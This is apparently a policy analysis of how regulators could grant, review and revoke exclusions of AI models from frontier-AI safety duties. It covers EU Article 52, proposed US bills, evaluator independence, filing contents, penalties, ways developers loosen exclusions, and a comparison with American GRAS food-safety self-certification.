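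To test whether the video model's original training helped it learn to program, the company can give an untrained network of the same size the same programming training. If both learn equally well, the original training contributed nothing. Training both networks with the full 1% of the original compute would cost about $5.6 million, more than the $4.5 million that reduced duties would save in the earlier example. Training both at 0.01% and 0.1% would cost about $610,000 in total. If these smaller runs show no advantage for the video model, and no sign of one emerging, the company has a reasonable case without the larger runs.

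The weapons claim takes more work to support because the model's videos might teach people laboratory techniques. OpenAI suspects that unwritten laboratory skill is a main obstacle for novices, and an accurate video of a technique could convey some of it. Virologists could grade the model's videos of harmless techniques. The claim holds if the videos get the important details wrong, even if they look convincing.

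The theft claim doesn't cover what the model could do in combination with other AI systems. An AI agent that can already move through a bank's network might use a cloned voice to get an employee's approval. The company could pair its model with a capable agent in 200 simulated calls and compare the results with those from older speech software that isn't a foundation model. If the agent gets approval 12 times with the new model and 11 times with the old software, the new model has added little. If it gets approval 60 times with the new model, the company should not get the exclusion.

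### A language model slightly weaker than a released one

Another company trains a general language model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It scores 160 on a broad index of ability, and a competitor's model that has been on sale for six months scores 162. The company argues that its own model must therefore be harmless.

| Claim | Does it hold? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It is weaker overall | Not established | More benchmarks and repeated runs |
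| It is therefore weaker at every dangerous task | No | Separate tests for each scenario |
| The released model is safe | Not in the relevant sense | A full assessment of that model without safeguards |
| People can already get the same help elsewhere | No, if "elsewhere" means other models | Comparison with other public sources |
| It failed all 40 attempts at a complete cyberattack | Yes, but this proves little | Easier prerequisite tasks and full elicitation |

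A two-point gap between models' scores may be noise. On Anthropic's index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with uncertainty ranges of roughly four or five points either way, and Anthropic called the scores statistically indistinguishable.

Even if one model really is less capable than another overall, it can still be better at some tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 shows that Sonnet did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.7 on four of five AI research tasks but better on the fifth, which involved writing a compiler (76.1% against 70.4%). A model that is weaker overall could likewise be stronger in virology.

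The competitor's safety record doesn't help much either, because six months without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a rare event and may be due to the competitor's safeguards. For example, a model would not be harmless just because it was slightly weaker than Mythos 5, which Anthropic used as a reference for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, and gave the public a version, Fable 5, with additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

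Even after 40 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be about 7%. The company could strengthen this evidence with easier tasks and further training, but the biology tests would probably rule out exclusion first. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 was below its AI research threshold because Mythos 5, a more capable model, had not reached it. But Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic wrote that the model's results were consistent with "significant uplift" to people with basic technical training. If the new model scores similarly with its safeguards removed, the company should withdraw its request for exclusion. It might still avoid repeating some tests by comparing the model with another, as the EU's Code allows for "similarly safe or safer" models, but the safeguards and the company's duties would remain.

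## Reviewing an exclusion and deciding when it ends

A law can let the developer decide whether its evidence justifies an exclusion, require the developer to notify the regulator, require a review by an independent evaluator, or require the regulator to approve each exclusion before it takes effect.

### Four ways to review an exclusion

| Procedure | Delay before duties fall | Cost of review | Who needs expertise | Likely error |
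|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides and keeps a record | None | Almost none | Developer | Dangerous models excluded without anyone outside knowing |
| Developer decides and notifies the regulator | None | A few days of agency time | Developer, and agency staff who can spot a weak filing | Dangerous models excluded because nobody reads the filing closely |
| Independent evaluator checks | One to two months | About $160,000, plus computing | Evaluator | Leniency, if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator |
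| Regulator approves first | Several months | Similar or higher, mostly at public expense | Regulator | Long delays and refusals of harmless models |

The delays and costs are rough estimates. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Four evaluators at $2,000 a day each would cost $160,000 over those 20 days.

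A private record is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. Notifying an agency is better, but it helps only if the agency has staff who can tell a good filing from a bad one. Early drafts of SB 1047 used a strict form of notification, in which the developer certified its reasons to a state agency under penalty of perjury.

How good does a reviewer have to be? Suppose one in ten of the models that developers want to exclude is dangerous. If developers decide alone and always in their own favor, 10% of exclusions are wrong. Now suppose an evaluator approves 95% of the harmless models and 20% of the dangerous ones:

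**share of exclusions that are wrong = (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%**

That barely meets the 97.5% confidence that the earlier calculation required for a possible $10 billion harm. An evaluator who approved 40% of the dangerous models would not meet it, because 4.5% of the exclusions would be wrong.

The regulator is slow to approve an exclusion, but the developer can sell the model in the meantime while meeting the full duties. If full duties cost $4.5 million a year more than reduced ones, a three-month wait costs the developer about $1.1 million.

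Approval needs written criteria. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. LawAI, a legal research group, called this "a de facto licensing regime" and argued that Congress urgently needed to pass a law creating a proper framework.

For a model above 10^26 FLOP, it is probably best to have an independent evaluator test the model and the regulator read the evaluator's report before deciding whether to exclude it. The model should stay fully covered until the regulator decides. Notification is enough for smaller exemptions, such as skipping a repeated test on a model that keeps its other duties.

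### The European procedure

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission decides whether to exclude a model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that a model will meet it, and can include arguments against the classification, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The notification must also contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it becomes aware of the model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

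If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficiently substantiated, the full duties still apply. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the duties while the provider waits, so a prudent provider would comply in the meantime.

The notification deadline can come awkwardly early. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, indicates that the two weeks can start when a developer reserves its computing. Suppose the video company reserves chips on March 1 for a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP that starts on April 1. On the 100,000 chips assumed earlier, the run ends around May 29. The company must notify the Commission by March 15, about 11 weeks before it has a finished model to test.

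At that point, the developer can describe the model's design and training data and give results from smaller versions, but it can't show that the finished model fails any test. A drafter should copy the early notice but let the developer file its evidence after training.

A provider whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later. The text gives no such right to a provider whose arguments failed at the notification stage, although that provider is the most likely to have better evidence later.

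No provider appears to have publicly reported using Article 52 to seek an exclusion. Some may have tried without it becoming public, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it receives. Enforcement is also new. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on August 24, 2026. Most models above 10^25 FLOP are also general language models, and their developers would struggle to argue that these models are harmless.

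### Licensed verifiers in the July FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act has no exclusion procedure, but it contains the most developed American proposal for outside review, which relies on independent verification organizations. The Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee these organizations under rules due within 180 days. A verifier could see a developer's unredacted records and assessments at any time. It could hire specialists for part of the work but would remain responsible for all of it. It could not make material misrepresentations in a report or opinion.

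Only very large developers would have to retain a verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not explain the limit, but the likely reasons are that large companies can bear the cost of continuous review much more easily and that few organizations can do the work. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a mature system of independent evaluation "does not yet exist." If every frontier developer needed a verifier at once, the agency might have to license weak ones.

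The limit makes sense for continuous review of a whole company but not for exclusions. The companies with the best claim to an exclusion are likely to be specialized ones like the video company, which may be far below the top tier. If an exclusion procedure is added to the bill, it should require every applicant, whatever its size, to submit a licensed verifier's report. A report on one model takes much less work than continuous review, and a small company can avoid the expense by not applying.

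Licensing does not make the verifier fully independent, because the developer still hires the verifier. The bill partly recognizes this problem by requiring the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on the verifiers' independence from the AI industry.

### Evaluators who certify themselves

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would also require outside evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a laboratory could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

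The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim reported that the draft contained no standards or licensing for evaluators and did not authorize the Commerce Department to set any. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

His criticism is persuasive. The ban on result-based pay stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but the evaluator still knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. In the earlier example, if competition led evaluators to approve 99% of harmless models and 60% of dangerous ones, 6.3% of exclusions would be wrong, nearly three times the share with the stricter evaluator.

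The evaluator's quality matters even more because, to block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluator. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. A lenient evaluator could therefore leave the department without the evidence it needed to go to court.

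Anthropic at first defended the draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then wrote that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that some of it could be improved. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said Anthropic would make clearer that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. He also said the bar for blocking a model could not be so high that the government never used the power.

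On December 7, chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledged mistakes in the process. He said the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

State standards would help, but they would not fix a federal system in which evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic's own June proposal had better answers. It warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. It also suggested exploring licensing for evaluators and paying them from a common fund. Random assignment is the most useful of these for exclusions, because an evaluator has little reason to please a client that cannot choose to rehire it.

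The evaluator also needs enough access to challenge the developer's conclusions. The EU's Code recommends access to versions of a model with minimal safeguards, where they exist. An exclusion review should always require such a version, because the exclusion test disregards safeguards. Anthropic gives a team from METR "employee-like access" to evaluate its systems, which shows that a laboratory can give outsiders much more access than most reviews require.

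### What the developer should file

A rationale should let a skeptical reader find its weakest point. The table lists what the developer should file and what it may leave out of the public version, though the agency and the evaluator should receive everything.

| Part of the filing | What it contains | What the public version may omit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, training compute, tools, and who can use it | Nothing, except exact compute if it is a trade secret |
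| Threat scenarios | How someone might use the model to cause each listed harm | Methods that would help an attacker |
| Tests | Scores, danger levels set in advance, and every elicitation method tried | Dangerous questions and answers, but not scores |
| Training | Main types of data, and subjects left out | Suppliers and exact proportions |
| Judgments | What the developer counted as safe and why it stopped testing | Nothing |
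| Outside review | The evaluator's report, including disagreements | The same material as above |
| Limits | Expiry date, and findings that would overturn the conclusion | Nothing |

Developers rarely disclose the judgments behind their safety evaluations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. For an exclusion, the developer might write that it stopped testing after three methods in a row failed to raise the score, and that it would have continued if any had raised it by two points, so that a reviewer can challenge the decision to stop.

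The July bill lets developers redact transparency reports to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those grounds are reasonable but broad, since a company could describe almost any test result as a trade secret. Anthropic's proposal adds that developers should redact only as necessary and note the nature of each redaction. It also says that a reader of a public risk report should "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone who has seen the unredacted version. This is a good standard, and the evaluator can check whether a report meets it because it has seen both versions.

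A named officer should sign the filing. Anthropic's proposal would have developers identify the officer primarily accountable for the safety framework and to certify their own compliance every year. For an exclusion, the head of the testing team should also sign the results. Otherwise, the officer could blame the testers for a misleading claim, and the testers could say they never saw the final text.

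### Penalties for a misleading filing

California's $1 million maximum fine also applies to misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That fine is too small to deter a developer from dishonestly claiming an exclusion. If the state has a 20% chance of detecting the deception, the expected fine is at most $200,000. If the exclusion saves the developer $4.5 million, the fine would have to be $22.5 million to cancel the gain.

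The July bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so the penalty for a false filing could reach $22.5 million in 23 days if courts treated it as a continuing violation. A drafter should state that a false filing is a continuing violation until the developer corrects it.

In Europe, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage exceeds the fixed amount once turnover passes €500 million. The Act expressly covers misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information, but is less clear about arguments a provider volunteers under Article 52. The Commission could remove the doubt by formally requesting the key facts again after receiving a filing.

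The law should not penalize honest mistakes. A developer that discovers an error and reports it promptly should lose the exclusion but pay no fine, since the threat of a fine would give it a reason to keep quiet.

### Events that should reopen an exclusion

An exclusion rests on evidence about one version of a model, used in certain ways, on a certain date. The developer should have to report any of the following events, and the agency should be able to reopen the exclusion without waiting for a report.

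| Event | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
| Further training | The new version is fully covered from its first internal use, unless the agency excludes it too |
| New tools, or a connection to another model | The developer needs a new decision before using them, unless the filing already tested that kind of tool |
| Planned release of the weights | The developer needs a new decision before release |
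| Theft of the weights, or another serious incident | Full duties return at once, while the agency reviews the cause |
| A better test method | The exclusion continues, but the developer must retest within 60 days |
| Expiry date | Full duties return unless the agency has renewed the exclusion |

The agency should be able to end an exclusion when the evidence no longer supports the original conclusion. It should not have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the developer had the burden of proof at the start.

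Releasing a model's weights needs a decision in advance because nobody can take them back afterward. The original tests should have allowed for further training by outsiders, but a release lets thousands of people try methods that the testers never considered. If the last full tests are eight months old, the developer should repeat them before releasing the weights.

A fixed expiry date catches slow changes that no single event reveals. One way to set it is to estimate how long better tools and methods would take to raise the model's score to the danger level:

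**years until the danger level = ln(danger level ÷ current score) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

In the earlier example, the danger level was 50% and the model's true score could be about 28%. The model would reach 50% in about 17 months if scores grow by half each year, 10 months if they double, and just over six if they triple. Because the growth rate is uncertain, a sensible expiry would be half the estimated time, capped at a year. That gives about eight months at the slowest of these rates and three at the fastest. Three months is so short that the agency should probably refuse the exclusion.

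### A model excluded in January and given coding tools in June

The video company's model receives an exclusion in January, partly because it solved none of 300 beginner programming exercises. The company then decides that the model should be able to write and run small programs for editing videos.

| Date | Event | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11 | The agency reduces the model's duties for one year | Excluded | Does not exist |
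| March 15 | Researchers publish a better elicitation method for video models | Excluded; retest due by May 14 | Does not exist |
| May 10 | The retest again finds no programming ability | Excluded | Does not exist |
| May 18 | The company starts training a copy on code, with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Excluded | In training |
| June 1 | Staff begin using the copy with coding tools | Excluded | Fully covered |
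| June 8 | Tests show that the copy solves 120 of the 300 exercises | Excluded, but under review | Fully covered |
| June 22 | The company releases the copy and publishes a transparency report | Excluded, but under review | Fully covered |

The full duties begin on June 1 instead of June 22 because they cover internal use. The company therefore needs to plan its assessment in May, while it is still training the new version.

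The January filing relied on the model's failure at 120 beginner exercises to rule out cyberattacks. Version 2 solves those exercises, so that reasoning no longer works, although solving them doesn't show that the model could rob a bank. The company can apply for a new exclusion, but it will need evidence from harder tasks and should expect the exclusion to expire sooner if the model is improving quickly.

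Version 1 needs a review even though nobody has changed it. The added training used only 0.75% of the original compute, which is within the 1% that the model clause requires a developer to allow for. The agency should ask how version 1 performs on the harder cyber tasks after the same training. If the video model again shows no advantage over an untrained network, its exclusion can probably continue.

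If the company had instead described the coding tools as a routine product update, and the law had tied the exclusion to the product's name, version 2 could have stayed excluded until January 11. The public could then have used it for more than six months under an exclusion based on tests of a model that could not program.

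## How exclusions become too loose and how to detect it

An exclusion tied to a product's name is fairly easy to catch, because the version in the filing won't match the version on sale. Most other failures are harder to detect. A filing can contain only true statements and still exempt a model from duties that should apply to it. Sometimes the developer files nothing, because its reported compute stays below the coverage threshold.

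### Splitting a run or stopping just short

As the earlier example of a published model showed, two companies can together train a model past SB 53's threshold without either becoming a frontier developer. They could also do this deliberately, with one company publishing partly trained weights so that the other could finish training them.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose rules that would stop most of this. The rules treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They normally exclude the compute behind free, open models, but count it if the same developer released the model within about six months before the new project began. A reviewer can look for contracts, shared staff or common investors, and for a release of weights shortly before another company's training run. Companies that cooperate without a contract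 could still escape these rules, so a drafter should cover any common plan, written or not.

A developer can also divide a training run among several cloud providers, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls "compute structuring." This doesn't lower the developer's legal compute total, but it hides the total from cloud companies that might otherwise notice a very large run. Dividing a run is getting easier because newer training methods need less communication between computers. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, for example, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. The paper describes the likelihood of anyone trying this as uncertain. Officials would struggle to notice if someone did, because they rely on developers' own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it compared had an independent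 technical way to check those figures.

Spending records can help check a developer's reported compute. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $125 million at the prices assumed earlier, but its accounts show $230 million of computing for the project. The difference would pay for another 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs, but the developer should be able to show where the money went. Casper and colleagues recommend itemized reports that an auditor can check. They also recommend separate cost and compute thresholds, so that the law covers a model that meets either one.

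They would also count more computing than the European Commission does, including what was used on discarded versions of a model. Their example of narrow accounting is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of R1, the model that helped train it. A sensible compromise is to make developers list all the computing they used but count only what shaped the finished model. A reviewer may learn something about the developer's plans from an abandoned run, but the run doesn't make the released model more dangerous.

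### Getting more ability from less training

Besides fine-tuning and distillation, the legal analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos covers two other ways to build a capable model below a compute threshold. One is *model expansion*, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the larger version. They estimate that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. With a 50% reduction, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to get a model about as good as one trained normally with 1.8 × 10^26. They suggest lowering the American threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

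The other is to spend more compute on each answer. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute, though they concede that the running costs may deter developers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes duties based on the compute a model uses after training.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra compute into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. That would be an awkward coverage rule because customers often choose how long a model reasons, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. It would be simpler to test the model at the highest setting anyone can use and require a new decision before the developer raises that limit. A reviewer should be suspicious if the developer advertises scores from a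 higher setting than the one in its filing.

### Whether developers cluster below thresholds

If developers were avoiding a threshold, unusually many models should fall just below it. Economists study taxes the same way, checking whether unusually many people report incomes just under the point where a higher rate begins. No published study appears to have run this test on AI models.

Public data couldn't settle whether developers deliberately keep models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that were probably below it but could have been above it. It estimated that six of the 33 used between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be unexpected if developers were trying hard to stay below the threshold. But these models came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025, so their developers had little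 reason to try.

The estimates are also too rough. When a developer doesn't publish enough about its training, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores, and these inferences are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily be estimated at anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25.

A regulator could do better if developers had to report every run within 30% of the threshold. Suppose 12 models used 7 to 10 × 10^25 FLOP and only three used 10 to 13 × 10^25. The lower range is wider in proportional terms, so somewhat more models would fall there by chance, but not four times as many. That gap would justify asking the developers of those 12 models for their original training plans.

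### Thresholds that developers choose

A developer that sets its own capability thresholds can keep a model below them without hiding any compute. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists such thresholds among the main ways that internal models may fall outside the laws meant to cover them.

The most detailed evidence comes from the research organization SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One researcher scored each area first, and two others then reviewed all the scores. The right-hand column shows the score for the area that includes thresholds, one of four areas that count equally toward the overall score.

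| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 51% | 28% |

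A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51% overall but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation. So a regulator can't fix weak thresholds just by telling companies to adopt the best existing practices. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and none documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept.

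The ranking itself deserves less weight. SaferAI chose a demanding benchmark and scored companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practices. The scores also don't reflect whether a threshold is set at the right level, so a company could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI scored.

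xAI's framework shows what a reviewer should look for. A draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them for that reason. But whenever a threshold moves or disappears shortly before or after a model would have crossed it, the developer should have to explain why and report the results under both versions.

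Another warning sign is a filing that treats a test result as the model's true ability. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks and found that none properly accounts for tests that miss a dangerous ability. They are very pessimistic about advanced AI in general, but this criticism doesn't depend on that. A developer that writes "the model is below the threshold" should also have to estimate the chance that the claim is wrong.

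For exclusions, the best remedy is to ignore the developer's thresholds, as the model clause does. For models that remain covered, an agency could set a minimum standard for each kind of risk and let developers choose stricter ones.

### Small increases that add up

Small permitted increases compound, as the earlier example with 2% steps showed. If each new model may score 5% higher than the last one released, ten steps allow an increase of about 63%:

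**1.05^10 ≈ 1.63**

Suppose experts agree that a model is dangerous once it scores 50 on a 100-question test, and the first model scored 32.

| Release | Score | Increase over the last model | Increase over the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 33.6 | 1.6 points | 5% |
| 5th | 40.8 | 1.9 points | 28% |
| 9th | 49.6 | 2.4 points | 55% |
| 10th | 52.1 | 2.5 points | 63% |

The tenth model is dangerous, but no release raised the score by more than 2.5 points, which is well within the margin of error of a 100-question test. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 only 24 days apart, and at that pace a developer would take ten steps in eight months. A developer with a model that was 20% more capable could also release three intermediate versions first, so that every release passed the test.

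A reviewer can detect this by plotting every model since the last full assessment on one chart. Besides fixing the reference model, a drafter can cap the total increase. With a cap of 10% above the last fully assessed model, the first 5% step would pass but the second would not, because two 5% steps compound to 10.25%.

The same thing can happen between companies. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both had "marginal risk" clauses, which let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Under Anthropic's clause, if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." If two companies take turns releasing models, each 5% more capable than the other's last one, capability rises by 63% in ten releases, yet each company can say it added very little. Paragraph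 (e) of the model clause prevents exclusions from loosening this way.

### Treating scattered information as public

A developer can stretch SB 53's exception for public information by finding a public source for each fact its model provides, even if nobody has put those facts together.

Suppose making a toxic chemical takes 12 steps, and the literature contains several conflicting versions of each. A novice with a search engine picks a working version half the time, while the model picks one 90% of the time. If the choices are independent, the novice gets all 12 right about once in 4,000 attempts. The model gets all 12 right 28% of the time, more than 1,000 times as often, although every fact it gives is public.

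The usual sign that an exclusion is too loose is a long list of citations, one for each fact, with no test of the whole task. Who found the sources also matters, because an expert who already knows the answer can find the right paper much faster than a novice. The developer should have to compare the model with ordinary search on a complete, harmless task of similar difficulty. A drafter could add that information counts as public only if a person without specialist training could find it in usable form, in one place, without a foundation model.

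Some frameworks go further and discount any harm that is possible by other means. Meta's thresholds apply to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) asks whether a model would still meet that test if another model, or a small group of experts, could do the same thing. If it wouldn't, each existing way to build a weapon would help justify excluding a model that provides a new one. Paragraph (c) of the model clause prevents this.

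### Models that are harmless only on their own

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) points out that companies now combine several models in a single product and that models build on one another's outputs. This is a problem for a law that treats each model separately.

Suppose an attack has five steps. Model A succeeds 80% of the time at each of the first three and 5% of the time at each of the last two. Model B succeeds 5% of the time at each of the first three and 80% of the time at each of the last two. Alone, A completes the attack about 0.13% of the time and B about 0.008%. If each model does the steps it is better at, together they complete the attack about 33% of the time.

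Meta's framework would also work poorly in this case. According to the Center for AI Policy, a model exceeds a threshold under that framework only if it has all of the abilities that a threat requires. Neither A nor B has all of them, so neither would exceed the threshold.

A reviewer should check the product's technical documentation for signs that it passes tasks between models, and should compare all of a developer's exclusions to see whether one model can do what another can't. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical, since ten models make 45 pairs. The developer can instead give an AI agent access to all ten and let it choose which to use. The test should also include the strongest models that outsiders can download, because customers will combine models in ways the developer doesn't control.

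However, almost any model looks dangerous when it works with a very capable agent, so the test needs to compare results with and without the model, as in the earlier trial of cloned voices.

### Reusing an old rationale

The rationale for excluding a model can go out of date even if the model stays the same, but few companies plan for this. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for committing to a regular testing schedule, and nine scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as changes in attackers' skill. Anthropic, however, got full marks for its testing schedule because it set intervals by both time and training compute.

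The easiest sign to spot is a mismatch of dates or versions, such as a filing from June that relies on tests of a model from January. Other signs include wording copied from an earlier filing and a tool list that omits something the product now offers. An expiry date forces the developer to file again, but the developer could submit the same document with a new date, so each renewal should list what has changed in the model, its tools, the available test methods and the threats. The developer should also repeat at least the test on which the model came closest to the danger level.

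### Self-declared safety in American food law

Since 1958, American food companies have been able to decide for themselves that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe," or GRAS. They can then sell it without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval or even notifying it.

*Food Safety* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that this system did not ensure the safety of all new GRAS ingredients. The FDA reviewed only the decisions that companies chose to send it, and it generally had no information about the others. It hadn't told companies how to document their decisions or checked whether they had made them properly. Under its own rules, the FDA should also reconsider an ingredient as new science emerges, but it hadn't done so systematically since the 1980s. Individuals and consumer groups had filed 11 petitions about GRAS ingredients, including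 salt and trans fats, between 2004 and 2008, and the FDA had ruled on the concerns in only one.

GAO made six recommendations and now counts four as implemented, mostly because the FDA issued guidance or finished a rule on voluntary notices. The two most relevant to AI exclusions, that the FDA require basic information about every GRAS decision and reconsider past decisions more systematically, are still open. A follow-up study, *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020), concluded that the agency had addressed only a few of the criticisms.

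In August 2026, HHS, the department that includes the FDA, announced a proposed rule that would make notification mandatory. The public can comment through December 9. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the FDA's reasons, which include inadequate safety analyses and products that stayed on sale after the agency had stopped evaluating a notice.

The rule would still be fairly mild. Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* notes that companies would have to notify the FDA but wouldn't need its approval, and that they would have 18 months to comply after the rule took effect. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*, companies could sell an ingredient while the FDA was reviewing it. For ingredients already on the market, they wouldn't have to submit their safety data at first.

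The auditors' main finding was that the FDA couldn't tell whether large numbers of GRAS ingredients were harmful. They didn't show that many were, although they noted that a few had later been banned. The FDA's lack of information is a good reason to require notice of every AI exclusion from the beginning, since it has taken 16 years to get from the auditors' recommendation to a proposed rule. Requiring notice should also be easier for AI. The FDA had long resisted mandatory notices because of the resources they would take, but an AI regulator would have far fewer products to track. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

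### The cost of covering harmless models

A law can also be too strict. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, argues that compute thresholds could direct too much scrutiny at large models that are no more dangerous than smaller ones, and could use up AI safety experts' limited time. Cohere has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but its point about scarce experts is serious. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which generally favors caution, also warns that a threshold below the frontier may create unnecessary burdens.

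The problem grows if the threshold stays fixed. Epoch expects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that raising the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would fit the bloc's wider effort to simplify its digital rules. It also saw a case for lowering the threshold, since DeepSeek had shown that developers could do more with less compute.

Good estimates of compliance costs are scarce, so the burden is uncertain. If full duties cost $5 million per model and light duties cost $500,000, as assumed earlier, they would equal about 3.6% and 0.4% of the cost of a $139 million training run of 10^26 FLOP. Few companies that can afford such a run are small.

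The burden is much heavier on developers of smaller models, and some ways of closing loopholes would cover them. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering thresholds tenfold for distilled models, which would make the threshold 10^24 FLOP in Europe. A training run of that size costs about $1.4 million. Full duties would cost more than three times that, and even light duties would cost more than a third of it. This is another reason to limit a distillation clause to developers that distill their own frontier models.

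For borderline models above the threshold, light duties can cost society less than either full coverage or full exclusion. If, as before, a wrong exclusion costs $200 million on average and 2.3% of exclusions are wrong, fully excluding a model has an expected cost of $4.6 million. The table is based on the assumption that light duties would prevent half of that loss and full duties all of it.

| Treatment | Cost of duties | Expected loss from mistakes | Total |
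|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties | $5 million | None | $5 million |
| Light duties | $0.5 million | $2.3 million | $2.8 million |
| Total exclusion | None | $4.6 million | $4.6 million |

Light duties would be better than total exclusion even if they prevented only 11% of the loss. But the result depends on the size of the possible harm, and the $200 million figure assumes a catastrophe that does $10 billion of damage. If a model's worst plausible outcome were $1 billion of damage, total exclusion would cost about $460,000 and light duties about $730,000, so the critics would be right about such models.

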